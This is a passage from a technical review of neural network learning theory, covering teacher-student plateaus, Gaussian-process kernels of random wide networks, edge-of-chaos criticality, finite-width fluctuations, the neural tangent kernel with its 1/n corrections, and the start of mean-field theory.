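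The imbalance grows as exp(ηα/τ), and Saad and Solla's formula for τ gives 15.2 for two neurons. With η = 0.1 and d = 1,000, the imbalance therefore takes about 152,000 examples to grow by a factor of e. A random start gives an initial imbalance of about 1/√d, which takes roughly 3.5 such periods to become large, so the plateau lasts very roughly 500,000 examples. At the same learning rate, the linear student would reach 5% of its initial error after 16,000 examples. For many neurons, τ is about 2πK, so wider networks stay on the plateau longer. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* also connects the plateau's length to the logarithm of the variance of the initial overlaps.

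The early growth of the imbalance does not change the error to first order, so the error stays nearly flat while the imbalance grows. The error during this period is not enough to predict when the plateau will end, because two students with almost the same error may have very different imbalances. The error followed a closed equation for the linear neuron, but with hidden neurons it has to be computed from a larger closed set of variables.

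Once the neurons have specialised, the error of a student with as many neurons as its teacher decays exponentially to zero if η is not too large. For two neurons, the limit on η is about 2.3, according to a formula that Goldt and colleagues quote. A student with too few neurons keeps an error proportional to the number of missing neurons. If a student has more neurons than its teacher, several of them may align with the same teacher neuron. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* studies a student with four neurons and a teacher with two, and the student's neurons split into two pairs.

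### How far the assumptions can be relaxed

Saad and Solla derived their equations by a physicist's argument for large d, without bounding how inaccurate the equations could be at finite d. Goldt and colleagues proved the result for smooth, bounded activation functions and a fixed number of hidden neurons. Over a fixed range of α, the expected gap between the real overlaps and the solution of the equations is at most a constant divided by √d. In their experiments with 784 inputs and four teacher neurons, the student's error in a single training run agreed closely with the theory.

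Training the output weights as well changed how surplus neurons behaved. With fixed output weights, surplus S-shaped neurons had no teacher neuron left to match and only fitted the noise in the teacher's outputs, so larger students ended with larger errors. When both layers learned, several student neurons shared each teacher neuron and averaged out some of the noise, so larger students ended with smaller errors. With ReLU neurons, student neurons did not specialise one-to-one to teacher neurons, and with both layers trained, the final error was about the same at every student size.

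Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022), in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, stated a general condition for closure that does not require a teacher network. A set of summary statistics of the weights obeys closed equations if, as the dimension grows, the average change in the statistics per step and the size of the random variation around it depend on the weights only through the statistics themselves. The paper suggests starting with a quantity of interest, such as the loss, and adding whatever other statistics the equations require until the set closes, though the set is not guaranteed to be small.

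Ben Arous and colleagues applied this to a two-layer network that classifies points from four clusters, where opposite clusters share a label, and needed 22 statistics. From random initial weights, training had a 29/32 probability of first reaching a classifier with substantial error, but the probability of reaching the best classifier approached 1 as they widened the network. Small differences in the initial weights can therefore lead to different outcomes, even when the statistics follow closed equations.

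Their analysis also explains the η² term in the linear law. This term remains for large d only when the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/d. If the rate shrinks faster, the term vanishes and SGD follows the path of gradient descent on the average loss.

The derivation assumes Gaussian inputs, but Gheissari and Jagannath (2025) proved in *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent* that the same equations hold for other input distributions with the same mean and variance, as long as the inputs are independent of one another. The initial weights and the teacher's weights must also be spread over many inputs, so that a neuron's summed input is made up of many small contributions and is close to Gaussian by the central limit theorem. When a few large weights dominate at the start, the equations can fail.

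Even with well-spread weights, the result does not extend to the small random fluctuations around the equations' fixed points. Gheissari and Jagannath constructed an example in which skewed inputs add a push there that Gaussian inputs do not. Such fluctuations help SGD leave an unstable fixed point, so the length of a plateau may depend on details of the data that don't matter during the rest of training.

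This theorem does not cover real images, whose pixels are strongly correlated. Goldt and colleagues replaced their Gaussian inputs with MNIST images of handwritten digits, with the teacher still supplying the answers, and found that the final error depended on the student's size in the same way. This result is encouraging, but it tests only the error at the end of training, not how the network changes along the way.

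The restriction to few hidden neurons is harder to remove, because the number of overlaps grows with the square of the number of neurons. If the student and teacher each have as many hidden neurons as inputs, there are about 1.5 times as many changing overlaps as student weights, so the overlaps no longer simplify the description. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) studies networks whose width grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Most overlaps stay at the random level of about 1/√d, and specialisation begins when individual overlaps rise above it. The number of examples needed for this grows as the width to the power r, where r depends on which polynomial component of the activation function drives the growth of the overlaps. If r is 3, doubling both the width and the number of inputs multiplies the number of examples by eight. Mean-field theory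 avoids the problem in very wide layers by describing the population of neurons as a whole.

*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) allows a wide teacher whose neurons contribute unequally, with strengths that fall as a power of their rank, and derives scaling laws for the error in terms of the student's width and the number of training steps. It still assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. Two later papers keep the original framework but change the network. *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning* (2026) derives the equations for networks with two outputs, and *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) treats oversized students whose neurons square their inputs. Under the equations for these quadratic networks, a student that starts with exactly zero overlap with its teacher never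 gains any, so learning depends on the small overlaps that a random start provides.

All of these results use each example only once, which keeps the next input independent of the current weights. Most image classifiers instead train on the same examples many times. Coolen and Saad (2000) showed in *Dynamics of learning with restricted training sets* that when the size of the training set is only proportional to the number of inputs, the summed inputs are no longer Gaussian and the particular examples in the set affect the dynamics. The overlaps then no longer contain enough information to describe training. Goldt and colleagues simulated this case and called a complete analytical treatment an open problem. Their simulated nonlinear networks behaved much as the theory predicts when the training set was large, but when it was small, students with more neurons than the teacher did best, which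 the theory had not predicted.

Using a teacher also involves a strong assumption about the task, that a few directions in the input determine the right answer. Computing R requires the teacher's weights. A network trained on photographs has no teacher, so its R is undefined unless a researcher first finds the directions in the data to use in place of the teacher's weights.

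## Wide networks before training: one kernel per layer

An untrained network can be described without a teacher because its weights are still random numbers with a known distribution. In a very wide layer, most of this randomness averages out, and a kernel describes what remains. Before applying its activation function, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias. Here, the kernel K(x, x′) is the average product of the values this sum takes for two network inputs x and x′. K(x, x), the average square for a single input, measures the size of the signal.

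### Why the summed inputs are Gaussian

Suppose that all weights and biases are independent with mean zero, that each weight has variance C_W/n, and that each bias is Gaussian with variance C_b. A neuron in layer l + 1 adds n terms of the form wⱼσ(zⱼ), where zⱼ is the summed input of neuron j in layer l, and then adds its bias. If the zⱼ are independent, so are the n terms. By the central limit theorem, their sum is then close to Gaussian when n is large, whatever the distribution of each term.

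Each term has mean zero, because its weight does, and variance (C_W/n)⟨σ(z)²⟩. The n terms together contribute C_W⟨σ(z)²⟩, which does not depend on the width. The same argument covers a second input x′ that passes through the same weights. The two summed inputs z and z′ are then jointly Gaussian, with covariance

Kₗ₊₁(x, x′) = C_b + C_W⟨σ(z)σ(z′)⟩.

The average on the right is over a Gaussian pair with variances Kₗ(x, x) and Kₗ(x′, x′) and covariance Kₗ(x, x′). The recursion starts from K₁(x, x′) = C_b + C_W(x·x′)/d, where d is the number of network inputs. Two neurons in the same layer have separate weights, so their summed inputs have zero covariance. Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so the condition required for the argument holds in every layer.

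Radford Neal showed in 1996 that a random network with one very wide hidden layer is a Gaussian process, meaning that its values at any finite list of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Halverson (2024), in *TASI Lectures on Physics for Machine Learning*, explains this result by writing the network as a sum of n independent functions with the same distribution. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) extended Neal's result to deeper networks by letting the layers become infinitely wide one after another, and *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) let the widths grow together. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of inputs has to stay fixed while the width grows.

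The recursion is closed, meaning that for two inputs, three numbers in one layer determine the corresponding three numbers in the next, without reference to any individual weight. The description is less compact for a whole dataset, because 50,000 images have 1.25 billion pairs, far more than the million weights between two layers of 1,000 neurons. The kernel is still manageable because each pair of inputs follows its own recursion, independently of the other images.

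### The critical weight variance

The ReLU function with zero biases gives the simplest nonlinear example. Half of the summed inputs are negative and become zero, and the other half pass through unchanged, so ⟨ReLU(z)²⟩ = K/2. The signal therefore obeys

Kₗ₊₁ = (C_W/2)Kₗ.

If C_W is 1.8, each layer multiplies the kernel K by 0.9, and after 50 layers about 0.5% of it is left. If C_W is 2.2, the factor is 1.1 and K grows about 117-fold. Typical summed inputs scale as the square root of K, so they shrink to about 7% of their original size in the first case and grow about 11-fold in the second. Only C_W = 2 keeps K the same at every depth.

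Gradients travel backwards through the same weights and slopes, so their average square changes by the same factor of C_W/2 per layer. If a network loses its signal on the way forward, its first layers therefore also receive almost no correction. To prevent this, Kaiming He and colleagues introduced a rule in 2015 that sets the biases to zero and draws the weights with variance 2/n. With 1,000 neurons per layer, the weights then have a standard deviation of about 0.045.

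Roberts and Yaida call such a setting critical. Under their general definition, neither the size of a signal nor the distance between two nearby inputs may grow or shrink exponentially with depth. The condition on distance matters because a network that makes all inputs alike is useless even if it preserves the size of their signals. For a smooth activation function, each layer multiplies a small squared distance by C_W⟨σ′(z)²⟩, where σ′ is the function's slope. Theorists call a setting ordered if this factor is below 1 and chaotic if it is above 1. They call the boundary between the two the edge of chaos.

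For tanh, the boundary is a line in the plane of C_W and C_b. Only its endpoint, C_W = 1 and C_b = 0, meets both of Roberts and Yaida's conditions. The signal still decays there because tanh flattens large values, but the decay is slow. For small K, the recursion is approximately Kₗ₊₁ = Kₗ − 2Kₗ², which gives Kₗ ≈ 1/(2l), or about 0.01 after 50 layers. The sigmoid has no critical setting. GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, has one at C_W ≈ 1.983 and C_b ≈ 0.173, close to the ReLU values.

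Criticality doesn't preserve everything. For two inputs of equal length at an angle ψ, a critical ReLU layer changes the angle according to

cos ψₗ₊₁ = cos ψₗ + (sin ψₗ − ψₗ cos ψₗ)/π.

In a wide ReLU network before training, two inputs at right angles are 71° apart after one layer, about 29° after ten and about 9° after fifty. At large depth l, the angle falls roughly as 3π/l. This is much slower than exponential decay, but very deep ReLU networks still map all inputs to nearly the same direction.

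### Fluctuations at finite width

The recursion replaces an average over the n neurons of a layer with its expected value. In a real network, the average varies slightly between initialisations. We can calculate the size of this variation exactly for a critical ReLU network with Gaussian weights.

Given the signals in one layer, the variance of the summed inputs in the next is

K̂ = (2/n)[ReLU(z₁)² + … + ReLU(zₙ)²].

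Each term 2·ReLU(z)² has mean K. Its mean square is 4 × ½ × 3K² = 6K², because the Gaussian variable z has an average fourth power of 3K² and ReLU sets half of the values to zero. The variance of one term is therefore 6K² − K² = 5K², and the variance of the average over n neurons is 5K²/n.

Every further layer multiplies the signal by a new random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n. A network of L layers, counting the output layer, has L − 1 such factors. The variance of the final K̂, relative to the square of its mean, is

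(1 + 5/n)^(L−1) − 1 ≈ 5(L − 1)/n.

The approximation on the right agrees with the first correction that Roberts and Yaida derive by a more general method. The coefficient is 2 for a network without nonlinearities and 2/3 for a tanh network, but in both cases the correction grows in proportion to L/n, the ratio of depth to width. The table compares a wide, shallow ReLU network with a narrow, deep one.

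| | n = 1,000, L = 10 | n = 100, L = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| L/n | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| First-order variance, 5(L − 1)/n | 0.045 | 2.45 |
| Exact variance | 0.046 | 9.9 |
| Median signal, relative to the mean | about 0.98 | about 0.29 |

In the first network, the signal varies by about 21% between initialisations, and the first-order formula is almost exact. In the second, the formula gives only a quarter of the true variance, so the expansion has failed. The mean signal also no longer describes a typical network, which keeps less than a third of its original signal. The mean stays at its starting value only because the signal explodes in a few networks. Roughly two thirds of initialisations end with between 6% and 140% of the original signal.

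The mean and median differ because each layer multiplies the signal by a random factor. If that factor is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the mean stays the same, but one factor of each kind multiplies the signal by 0.99, so the median shrinks with depth. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, argues that this explains a disagreement over whether finite width moves the edge of chaos. Calculations had mostly averaged over networks and showed no shift at first order, whereas simulations of individual networks showed the edge moving to larger weights. For ReLU, raising C_W from 2 to 2e^(5/(2n)), or about 2.05 when n is 100, keeps the median signal constant but does not reduce the spread.

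Finite width also makes the neurons of a layer depend on one another. They share the same K̂, so if one neuron has an unusually large summed input, the others are more likely to have one too. Across initialisations, a neuron's summed input follows a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, which has heavier tails than a single Gaussian. According to Roberts and Yaida, infinitely wide networks don't learn features because they lack these dependencies. More depth therefore increases both a network's capacity to learn features and the risk that a particular initialisation is unusable.

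### Depth as a scale

When physicists use renormalisation to average out small-scale detail, the quantities that remain change at each step. For example, the effective charge of an electron depends on the distance at which an experiment probes it. Roberts and Yaida point out that the kernel recursion has the same structure, with depth in place of length scale. They average over the first layer to get the distribution of the second, then over the second to get the third, and so on until only the output is left.

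The comparison gives a precise test of whether finite width matters in a deep network. Physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows under repeated averaging and irrelevant if it shrinks. The relative variance of the kernel is relevant, because it grows by about 5/n per layer in a ReLU network of width n. If it shrank instead, deeper networks would increasingly resemble infinitely wide ones, and the Gaussian theory would be enough.

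Renormalisation also explains why different materials can behave identically near a phase transition, because most of their microscopic differences fade at large scales. Activation functions fall into classes in a similar way. At their critical settings, tanh and sine both give a signal that falls as 1/l and fluctuations with the same coefficient of 2/3. ReLU belongs to a different class, in which the signal keeps its size. In *Structures of Neural Network Effective Theories*, lecture slides on work with Banta, Cai and Craig, Zhang adds that one critical condition is enough to stop exponential growth in the correlations among any number of neurons. This was not obvious, because there are infinitely many such correlations and only two variances to adjust.

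Both procedures average repeatedly. In a physical system, each step removes short-range detail and leaves fewer variables, but a random layer has as many neurons as the layer before it, and nothing in it corresponds to a longer distance. Roberts and Yaida also connect the procedure to the picture of a network that combines edges into fur and fur into cats, but that picture concerns learned features, a separate question.

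### Tests of the predictions

The infinite-width theory predicts which networks can train. In *Deep Information Propagation* (2016), Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues calculated how many layers a signal can cross at given values of C_W and C_b. They found that random networks train when the signal can reach the other end, and that the number of layers it can cross becomes unlimited at the edge of chaos. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, destroys the critical point and so limits the depth. According to *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023), the edge of chaos is necessary for the best training but not sufficient, because tanh neurons saturate along part of it.

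There is less published evidence for the finite-width corrections. Roberts and Yaida write that they checked all their formulas numerically but chose not to print the plots. Zhang's slides include a numerical check of the correlations among four summed inputs in critical ReLU networks up to about 30 layers deep.

Caesar tested the role of L/n more directly by sending 128 pairs of inputs through random tanh networks and estimating how much information about their similarity survived. When the signals were small enough, the estimate depended on width and depth only through their ratio, and it fitted ½log₂(1 + 1.2n/L) bits per pair. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Caesar used a language model to write the code and draft the text, so an independent replication would be valuable.

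Caesar also trained networks of width 64 on MNIST, with 100 initialisations per setting and no normalisation layers or skip connections. ReLU networks with He's rule reached an average accuracy of 91.0% with 32 hidden layers but only 49.1% with 96. The 32-layer networks have almost the same ratio of depth to width as the second network in the table, so networks can still train after the first-order expansion has failed. The larger C_W that preserves the median signal did not help the 96-layer networks, which reached 48.0%.

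Comparing two kinds of random weights gives clearer evidence that fluctuations do harm. Orthogonal weight matrices rotate signals without stretching some more than others, which removes much of the random variation in size. They have the same infinite-width edge of chaos as independent Gaussian weights. With tanh neurons, C_W = 1 and 96 hidden layers, networks reached 71.3% accuracy with Gaussian weights and 94.3% with orthogonal weights. A theory with only the infinite-width kernel would not have predicted this difference.

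### Residual networks and transformers

Most deep networks in current use are not plain stacks of layers. In a residual network, each layer adds its result to the signal it received instead of replacing it. If the added part has a scale factor γ, a ReLU layer with zero biases changes the signal according to

Kₗ₊₁ = (1 + γ²C_W/2)Kₗ.

The cross-term vanishes because the new weights have mean zero. With C_W = 2 and γ = 1, the signal doubles at every layer and grows by a factor of about 10¹⁵ over 50 layers. With γ² = 1/50, it grows by a factor of only 2.7. Each layer also replaces only a small part of the signal with a new random sum, so fluctuations build up more slowly. Roberts and Yaida find that residual connections allow a larger ratio of depth to width before the effective theory breaks down.

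Transformers have residual connections too, but their attention layers combine signals from different positions in a text, so their kernel must compare positions as well as inputs. Their normalisation layers also reset the size of the signal. Averaging one layer at a time still makes sense, but the recursion is different and the coefficient of 5 does not apply.

### Similarity before learning

These kernels describe untrained networks, so they contain nothing learned from data. They depend on the inputs, the architecture and the variances of the weights and biases, but not on the labels. Swapping the labels "cat" and "dog" throughout a dataset would leave every kernel unchanged.

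In the formula for the ReLU angle, a larger angle between two inputs always gives a larger angle in the next layer. Suppose three photographs have the same overall brightness, measured by the length of their vectors of pixel values, and a cat on grass is closer in angle to a dog on grass than to a cat on a sofa. An infinitely wide, untrained ReLU network with zero biases keeps that order at every depth. Changing the order requires training. In very wide networks, a second kernel, the neural tangent kernel, describes how training affects the outputs.

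## Training wide networks: the neural tangent kernel and its corrections

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes how the weight changes in a training step affect a network's outputs. In a wide enough network, the NTK hardly changes during training, so learning can be described by a closed set of equations for the outputs, without tracking individual weights.

### One step of gradient descent

Suppose the loss is half the sum of the squared errors on P training inputs, x₁ to x_P, whose right outputs are y₁ to y_P. One step of gradient descent changes each weight or bias θⱼ by

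Δθⱼ = −η Σ_d (∂f(x_d)/∂θⱼ)(f(x_d) − y_d),

where d runs over the training inputs. If the step is small, the output on any input x changes by the sum of (∂f(x)/∂θⱼ)Δθⱼ over all the weights and biases. Substituting the first formula into this sum gives

Δf(x) = −η Σ_d Θ(x, x_d)(f(x_d) − y_d), with Θ(x, x′) = Σⱼ (∂f(x)/∂θⱼ)(∂f(x′)/∂θⱼ).

The function Θ is the NTK. Every training error pushes on the output at x, and the kernel sets how hard.

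The network with two hidden neurons from earlier, f(x) = 2·ReLU(3x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1), has six weights and biases, so its kernel is a sum of six products. Its values include Θ(2, 2) = 137, Θ(2, 0.5) = 17 and Θ(2, −1) = 0. A small training step on x = 2 that raises the output there by 0.1 also raises the output at x = 0.5 by about 0.012. The output at x = −1 doesn't change, because both neurons are off there.

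In the rescaled version of this network, Θ(2, 2) is about 3,920, so the kernel captures how differently the two versions respond to training.

### Training with a fixed kernel

The formula for Δf is not a closed description, because the kernel depends on the weights, which change at every step. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that at infinite width, the kernel does not depend on the random initial weights and stays constant throughout training.

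Suppose the output of a network with one hidden layer is a sum over n neurons divided by √n, and the size of the initial weights does not depend on n. The derivative of the output with respect to any single weight is then of order 1/√n. Each weight changes by about that much during training, and so does each hidden activation. A neuron's contribution to the output changes by only about 1/n, but the contributions of all n neurons change in the direction that reduces the error, so their total effect on the output doesn't shrink with width. With 10,000 neurons, activations that change by about 1% each can be enough to fit the data.

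With a fixed kernel, training becomes a linear problem. Let e_d be the error on training input d, and let t be the learning rate times the number of steps. For small steps,

de_d/dt = −Σ_c Θ(x_d, x_c)e_c.

Take two training inputs for which the kernel is 1 between each input and itself and 0.8 between the two. Half the sum of the errors, s = (e₁ + e₂)/2, and half their difference, δ = (e₁ − e₂)/2, then evolve separately:

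ds/dt = −1.8s and dδ/dt = −0.2δ.

The shared error decays nine times as fast as the difference. It falls to 5% of its starting value by t = 1.7, while the difference takes until t = 15. If the network starts with an error of 1 on the first input and none on the second, the errors at t = 1 are 0.49 and −0.33. Training has made the second output wrong because the two inputs are similar under the kernel, and the network needs a long time to learn to tell them apart.

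The numbers 1.8 and 0.2 are the eigenvalues of the 2 × 2 table of kernel values. With P training inputs there are P eigenvalues, each with its own pattern of errors that decays at its own rate. Jacot and colleagues suggest this as a reason to stop training early, when the network has mostly learned the patterns with large eigenvalues and the rest may be mainly noise.

The theory also gives the final output on new inputs. If all outputs start at zero, training ends at

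f(x) = Σ_d Θ(x, x_d)c_d,

where the coefficients c_d are the ones that make f fit every training output exactly. Statisticians call this kernel regression. Suppose the right outputs for the two inputs above are 1 and −1. The coefficients are then 5 and −5, and a new input with kernel values of 0.95 and 0.85 gets an output of 0.5.

*Notes on Neural Tangent Kernels*, a tutorial with small experiments, shows that the kernel changes less during training as the network gets wider. The networks have one input, one output and hidden neurons that square their summed inputs. The kernel changed considerably with 2 hidden neurons and still moved noticeably with 10, but it was nearly constant with 1,000. The task was very simple, so these results don't show how wide an image classifier must be for its kernel to stay nearly constant.

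A network of moderate width can also keep its kernel almost fixed if its output is multiplied by a large enough constant, because tiny changes to the weights can then fit the data. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a student network with 200 ReLU neurons learned from a teacher network with three. With a multiplier of 30, the student's weights barely moved, although the loss fell. With a multiplier of 0.1, they grew and clustered around the directions of the teacher's neurons. Theorists call the first kind of training lazy and the second rich.

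### How eigenvalues predict test error

The same idea extends from the training set to the whole distribution of inputs. There, the kernel splits any target function into independent patterns, each with an eigenvalue λᵢ. After training on P examples without noise until the fit is exact, the network has learned on average a fraction

qᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ)

of pattern i. The constant κ takes whatever value makes all the fractions add up to P. The examples therefore provide a fixed budget, and patterns with large eigenvalues use it up first. If the target contains an amount vᵢ of pattern i, the expected squared error on new inputs is approximately

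[P/(P − Σᵢqᵢ²)] Σᵢ(1 − qᵢ)²vᵢ².

Suppose a kernel has ten patterns with eigenvalue 1 and a thousand with eigenvalue 0.001, and the network trains on 100 examples. Then κ is about 0.0101, and the network learns 99% of each strong pattern but only 9% of each weak one. It fits the training examples perfectly whichever patterns make up the target. The test error is about 0.01% of the target's average square if the target consists of strong patterns, and about 101%, slightly worse than always predicting zero, if it consists of weak ones.

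Simon and colleagues reproduce a 2023 comparison in which predictions from the eigenvalues closely matched the test performance of trained networks. They add that linearised models also show scaling laws and double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again as the model grows.

This dependence on the target helps explain why networks that can memorise random labels still generalise well from real ones. *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, recounts experiments from 2016 in which standard image classifiers memorised random labels, one of them reaching 95.2% training accuracy on ImageNet. No measure of complexity that ignores the data can explain why the same kind of network succeeds with real labels. The kernel theory does take the data into account, since random labels put most of their weight on patterns with small eigenvalues. A commenter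 on the post points out that kernel methods can reproduce generalisation on MNIST.

### What a fixed kernel cannot learn

The budget also shows where the theory fails. An untrained, fully connected network with Gaussian weights has no preferred direction in its inputs. Suppose the inputs are 100-dimensional vectors with equal norm, equally likely to point in any direction. By symmetry, all patterns of the same polynomial degree have the same eigenvalue. There are about 5,000 patterns of degree two and about 170,000 of degree three.

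Now suppose the target is a single cubic pattern that depends on one direction. A fixed kernel cannot favour this pattern over the other 170,000, so it must learn them all at the same rate, and it needs at least 150,000 examples to learn 90% of the target. Specifying the direction takes only 100 numbers, so a network that could find it would have a far easier problem. Simon and colleagues cite proofs that nonlinear networks learn such targets from fewer examples than kernel methods do, because the networks adapt their features to the directions that matter. They conclude that linearised models often overestimate how much data a network needs.

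Roberts and Yaida also point out that at infinite width the trained network does not depend on the details of the learning algorithm, whereas experimenters find that real networks do.

A fixed kernel may still describe the later training of a network that has already learned good features. The main candidate is fine-tuning, in which developers adapt a pretrained language model to a particular task. Simon and colleagues cite Malladi and colleagues (2023) and Ren and Sutherland (2025) as evidence that fine-tuning is close to linear in the weights. This fits with the failure above, because a pretrained model's kernel comes from weights that training has already shaped. A theory of fine-tuning could therefore take the kernel as given, but it wouldn't explain how pretraining produced it.

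### The first correction in 1/n

Roberts and Yaida try to recover feature learning by including finite-width corrections. They expand the trained output around the initial weights. At infinite width, only the output and its first derivatives with respect to the weights matter, and the first derivatives determine the NTK. At order 1/n, where n is the width, the second and third derivatives also contribute, so the kernel changes during training and the result depends on the learning algorithm. A one-layer network has a fixed kernel because it is linear in its weights. The kernel starts to change at the second layer, and the change grows with depth.

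A very small model shows the effect exactly. Consider a network with n linear hidden neurons,

f = (a₁w₁ + … + aₙwₙ)/√n,

that trains on one example with input 1 and right output m. Its kernel is Θ = Σᵢ(aᵢ² + wᵢ²)/n. Applying gradient descent with small steps to the aᵢ and wᵢ gives

df/dt = −Θ(f − m) and dΘ/dt = −(4/n)f(f − m).

These two equations are closed, so the output and the kernel replace all 2n weights. At infinite width, the second equation makes Θ constant. At finite width, Θ² − 4f²/n stays the same during training, so if the network starts with f = 0 and Θ = 2, the kernel ends at 2√(1 + m²/n). To first order in 1/n, this is 2 + m²/n. The table gives both values for m = 10.

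| Width n | Final kernel, exact | Final kernel, to first order in 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 100 | 2.83 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 6.63 | 12.00 |

The correction is very accurate while the kernel changes by a few per cent, but useless once the kernel has to triple. If the input is a vector, training also moves every wᵢ along the direction of the training example, so the kernel grows most in that direction. This is a simple form of feature learning, since the network becomes more sensitive to the direction it was trained on.

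Finite width improves the test loss only in some cases. *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks* (2022) calculates the first finite-width correction to this loss for networks trained by Bayesian inference, which averages over all possible settings of the weights, counting each in proportion to how plausible the data make it. For ReLU networks, the sign of the correction depends on a single number, and the finite network can do better than the infinitely wide one only if this number is below 1.

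### The predicted best ratio of depth to width

Roberts and Yaida look for the best compromise between the benefits and the risks of depth with a calculation on untrained networks. They split the neurons of the last layer into two equal halves and compute the mutual information between them, which measures how much the values in one half reveal about those in the other. At infinite width it is zero. For a last layer of k neurons, a ratio r = L/n and a single input, they find

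I ≈ (k²/32)(νr)² − [k²(20 + 3k)/192](νr)³.

The constant ν is the fluctuation coefficient from the untrained theory, 5 for ReLU and 2/3 for tanh. As r increases from zero, the information first rises and then falls, with a maximum at

r* = 4/[(20 + 3k)ν].

With ten outputs, the best depth-to-width ratio, r*, is 0.016 for ReLU and 0.12 for tanh. At a width of 1,000, the best depth would be about 16 layers for ReLU and 120 for tanh. Even at the maximum, the two halves share less than 0.01 bits of information, which Roberts and Yaida attribute to the network not having learned anything yet.

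Roberts and Yaida derive this value by assuming that information shared between neurons is desirable, not by measuring test accuracy. They base the assumption partly on an analogy with methods that train networks on unlabelled data by maximising a similar quantity. It leads to strange results for tasks with many classes. With 1,000 outputs, as for ImageNet, the formula gives an optimal depth of about a quarter of a layer for a ReLU network of width 1,000.

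Experiments on real networks support the general idea of balancing width and depth more than the exact value of r*. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) reports that earlier studies of convolutional networks usually found the best accuracy this way. Roberts and Yaida also describe r* as the boundary between networks that their theory covers and networks too deep to train. But Caesar's 32-layer ReLU networks exceeded r* about thirtyfold and still trained. Their accuracy was poor for MNIST, so a shallower network may well be better.

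Residual connections increase the optimal depth. Suppose each layer adds its result to a copy of its input multiplied by g, with g between 0 and 1. For ReLU, Roberts and Yaida's formula for ν then becomes (1 − g²)(5 − g²), provided that C_W is reduced to 2(1 − g²) to keep the signal steady. With g² = 0.9 and ten outputs, the best depth at width 1,000 rises from 16 layers to about 195. This agrees with practical experience that residual connections make very deep networks trainable. The calculation also predicts that residual connections reduce the shared information in networks shallower than the original optimum, so by this criterion those networks should not use them.

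### The objection to expanding around the kernel limit

A commenter on *the paper that killed deep learning theory* raised a more basic objection, that the NTK with higher-order corrections "still has most of the bad generalization properties of NTK". The commenter argued that this is because the expansion always starts from a trivial theory, in which the network has learned no structure. Other starting points already contain learned structure, and the commenter expects these to generalise better.

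With 1,700 examples, a fixed kernel learns at most 1% of the cubic target. To learn 90%, the kernel would need an eigenvalue for that target roughly 900 times as large, with its other eigenvalues about the same. A correction that is accurate only for small changes in the kernel can move the eigenvalue in the right direction, but it can't describe a change this large. Adding more terms to the expansion may not help, because in the linear model above the series in m²/n stops converging once m² exceeds n.

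Roberts and Yaida would answer that their calculation only starts at infinite width. They regard the theory at order 1/n, where n is the width, as the simplest model of deep learning that includes both feature learning and the influence of the learning algorithm. They also argue that most useful networks have a small ratio of depth L to width n, so the first correction should be quantitatively accurate. This is a good defence for networks whose kernels change little, but a small L/n does not guarantee that the kernel will change little. Simon and colleagues' student with a multiplier of 0.1 had one hidden layer of 200 neurons, and its weights still changed substantially.

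Elsewhere in the LessWrong discussion, an admirer of the book defended it as a modern treatment of the NTK that connects it to older research, but guessed that mean-field theory was the more relevant description. Mean-field theory takes a different infinite-width limit, in which the features change. The commenter who raised the objection says that mean-field theory recovers the method networks learn for modular addition (adding numbers as on a clock face), while the NTK does not. The commenter also claims a much broader result, that mean-field theory can explain generalisation from a manageable number of examples whenever a small circuit can carry out the task. That work was unpublished at the time and covered only Bayesian learning, not SGD.

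## Mean-field theory: the neurons as a population

The kernel of a very wide network stays fixed during training if the network divides its output by √n, where n is the width. Dividing by n instead gives a different infinite-width limit, in which training still changes the hidden activations substantially. Theorists call this the mean-field limit because each neuron responds to the average effect of all the others.

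### Dividing the output by n

Take a network with one hidden layer and the output

f(x) = (1/n)[a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₙσ(wₙ·x)],

where wᵢ stands for the weights into neuron i and aᵢ for the weight out of it. To raise the output by 1, the neurons have to raise aᵢσ(wᵢ·x) by 1 on average, whether there are a hundred of them or a million. With division by √n, an average rise of 1/√n is enough. The gradient for each weight also shrinks as 1/n, so the learning rate has to grow in proportion to n, or a wide network would hardly train at all.

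The linear network from the last section shows the difference exactly. It has the output (a₁w₁ + … + aₙwₙ)/√n and learns to return m for the input 1. Now replace the factor 1/√n with α/n, where α is an adjustable output multiplier. If the output starts at zero and the average of aᵢ² + wᵢ² starts at 2, training takes this average to

2√(1 + m²/α²).

The width no longer appears. Setting α = √n recovers the earlier result that the weights of an infinitely wide network don't change. For m = 1, the average squared weight grows by 0.06% at α = 30, by 41% at α = 1 and about tenfold at α = 0.1.

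The student network in the last section, which had 200 ReLU neurons, trained lazily at a multiplier of 30 and richly at 0.1. Simon and colleagues reproduced that experiment from Chizat and colleagues (2019). It used the same factor α/n, with α as the multiplier. At a width of 200, the usual division by √n corresponds to α = 14, so the lazy student had only about twice the usual output scale. Simon and colleagues compare lazy training to a small force that deforms a material slightly without rearranging its atoms, and rich training to a larger deformation that rearranges them.

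### An equation for the population

In the mean-field limit, a distribution ρ(a, w) replaces the list of neurons. It gives the density of neurons with each combination of outgoing weight a and incoming weights w. The output is then an average over the population:

f(x) = ∫ a σ(w·x) ρ(a, w) da dw.

The order of the neurons has disappeared from the description, since a density does not number them.

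Suppose the loss is half the average squared error and y(x) is the right output. After the learning rate has been scaled up by n, gradient descent in small steps moves each neuron downhill on the function
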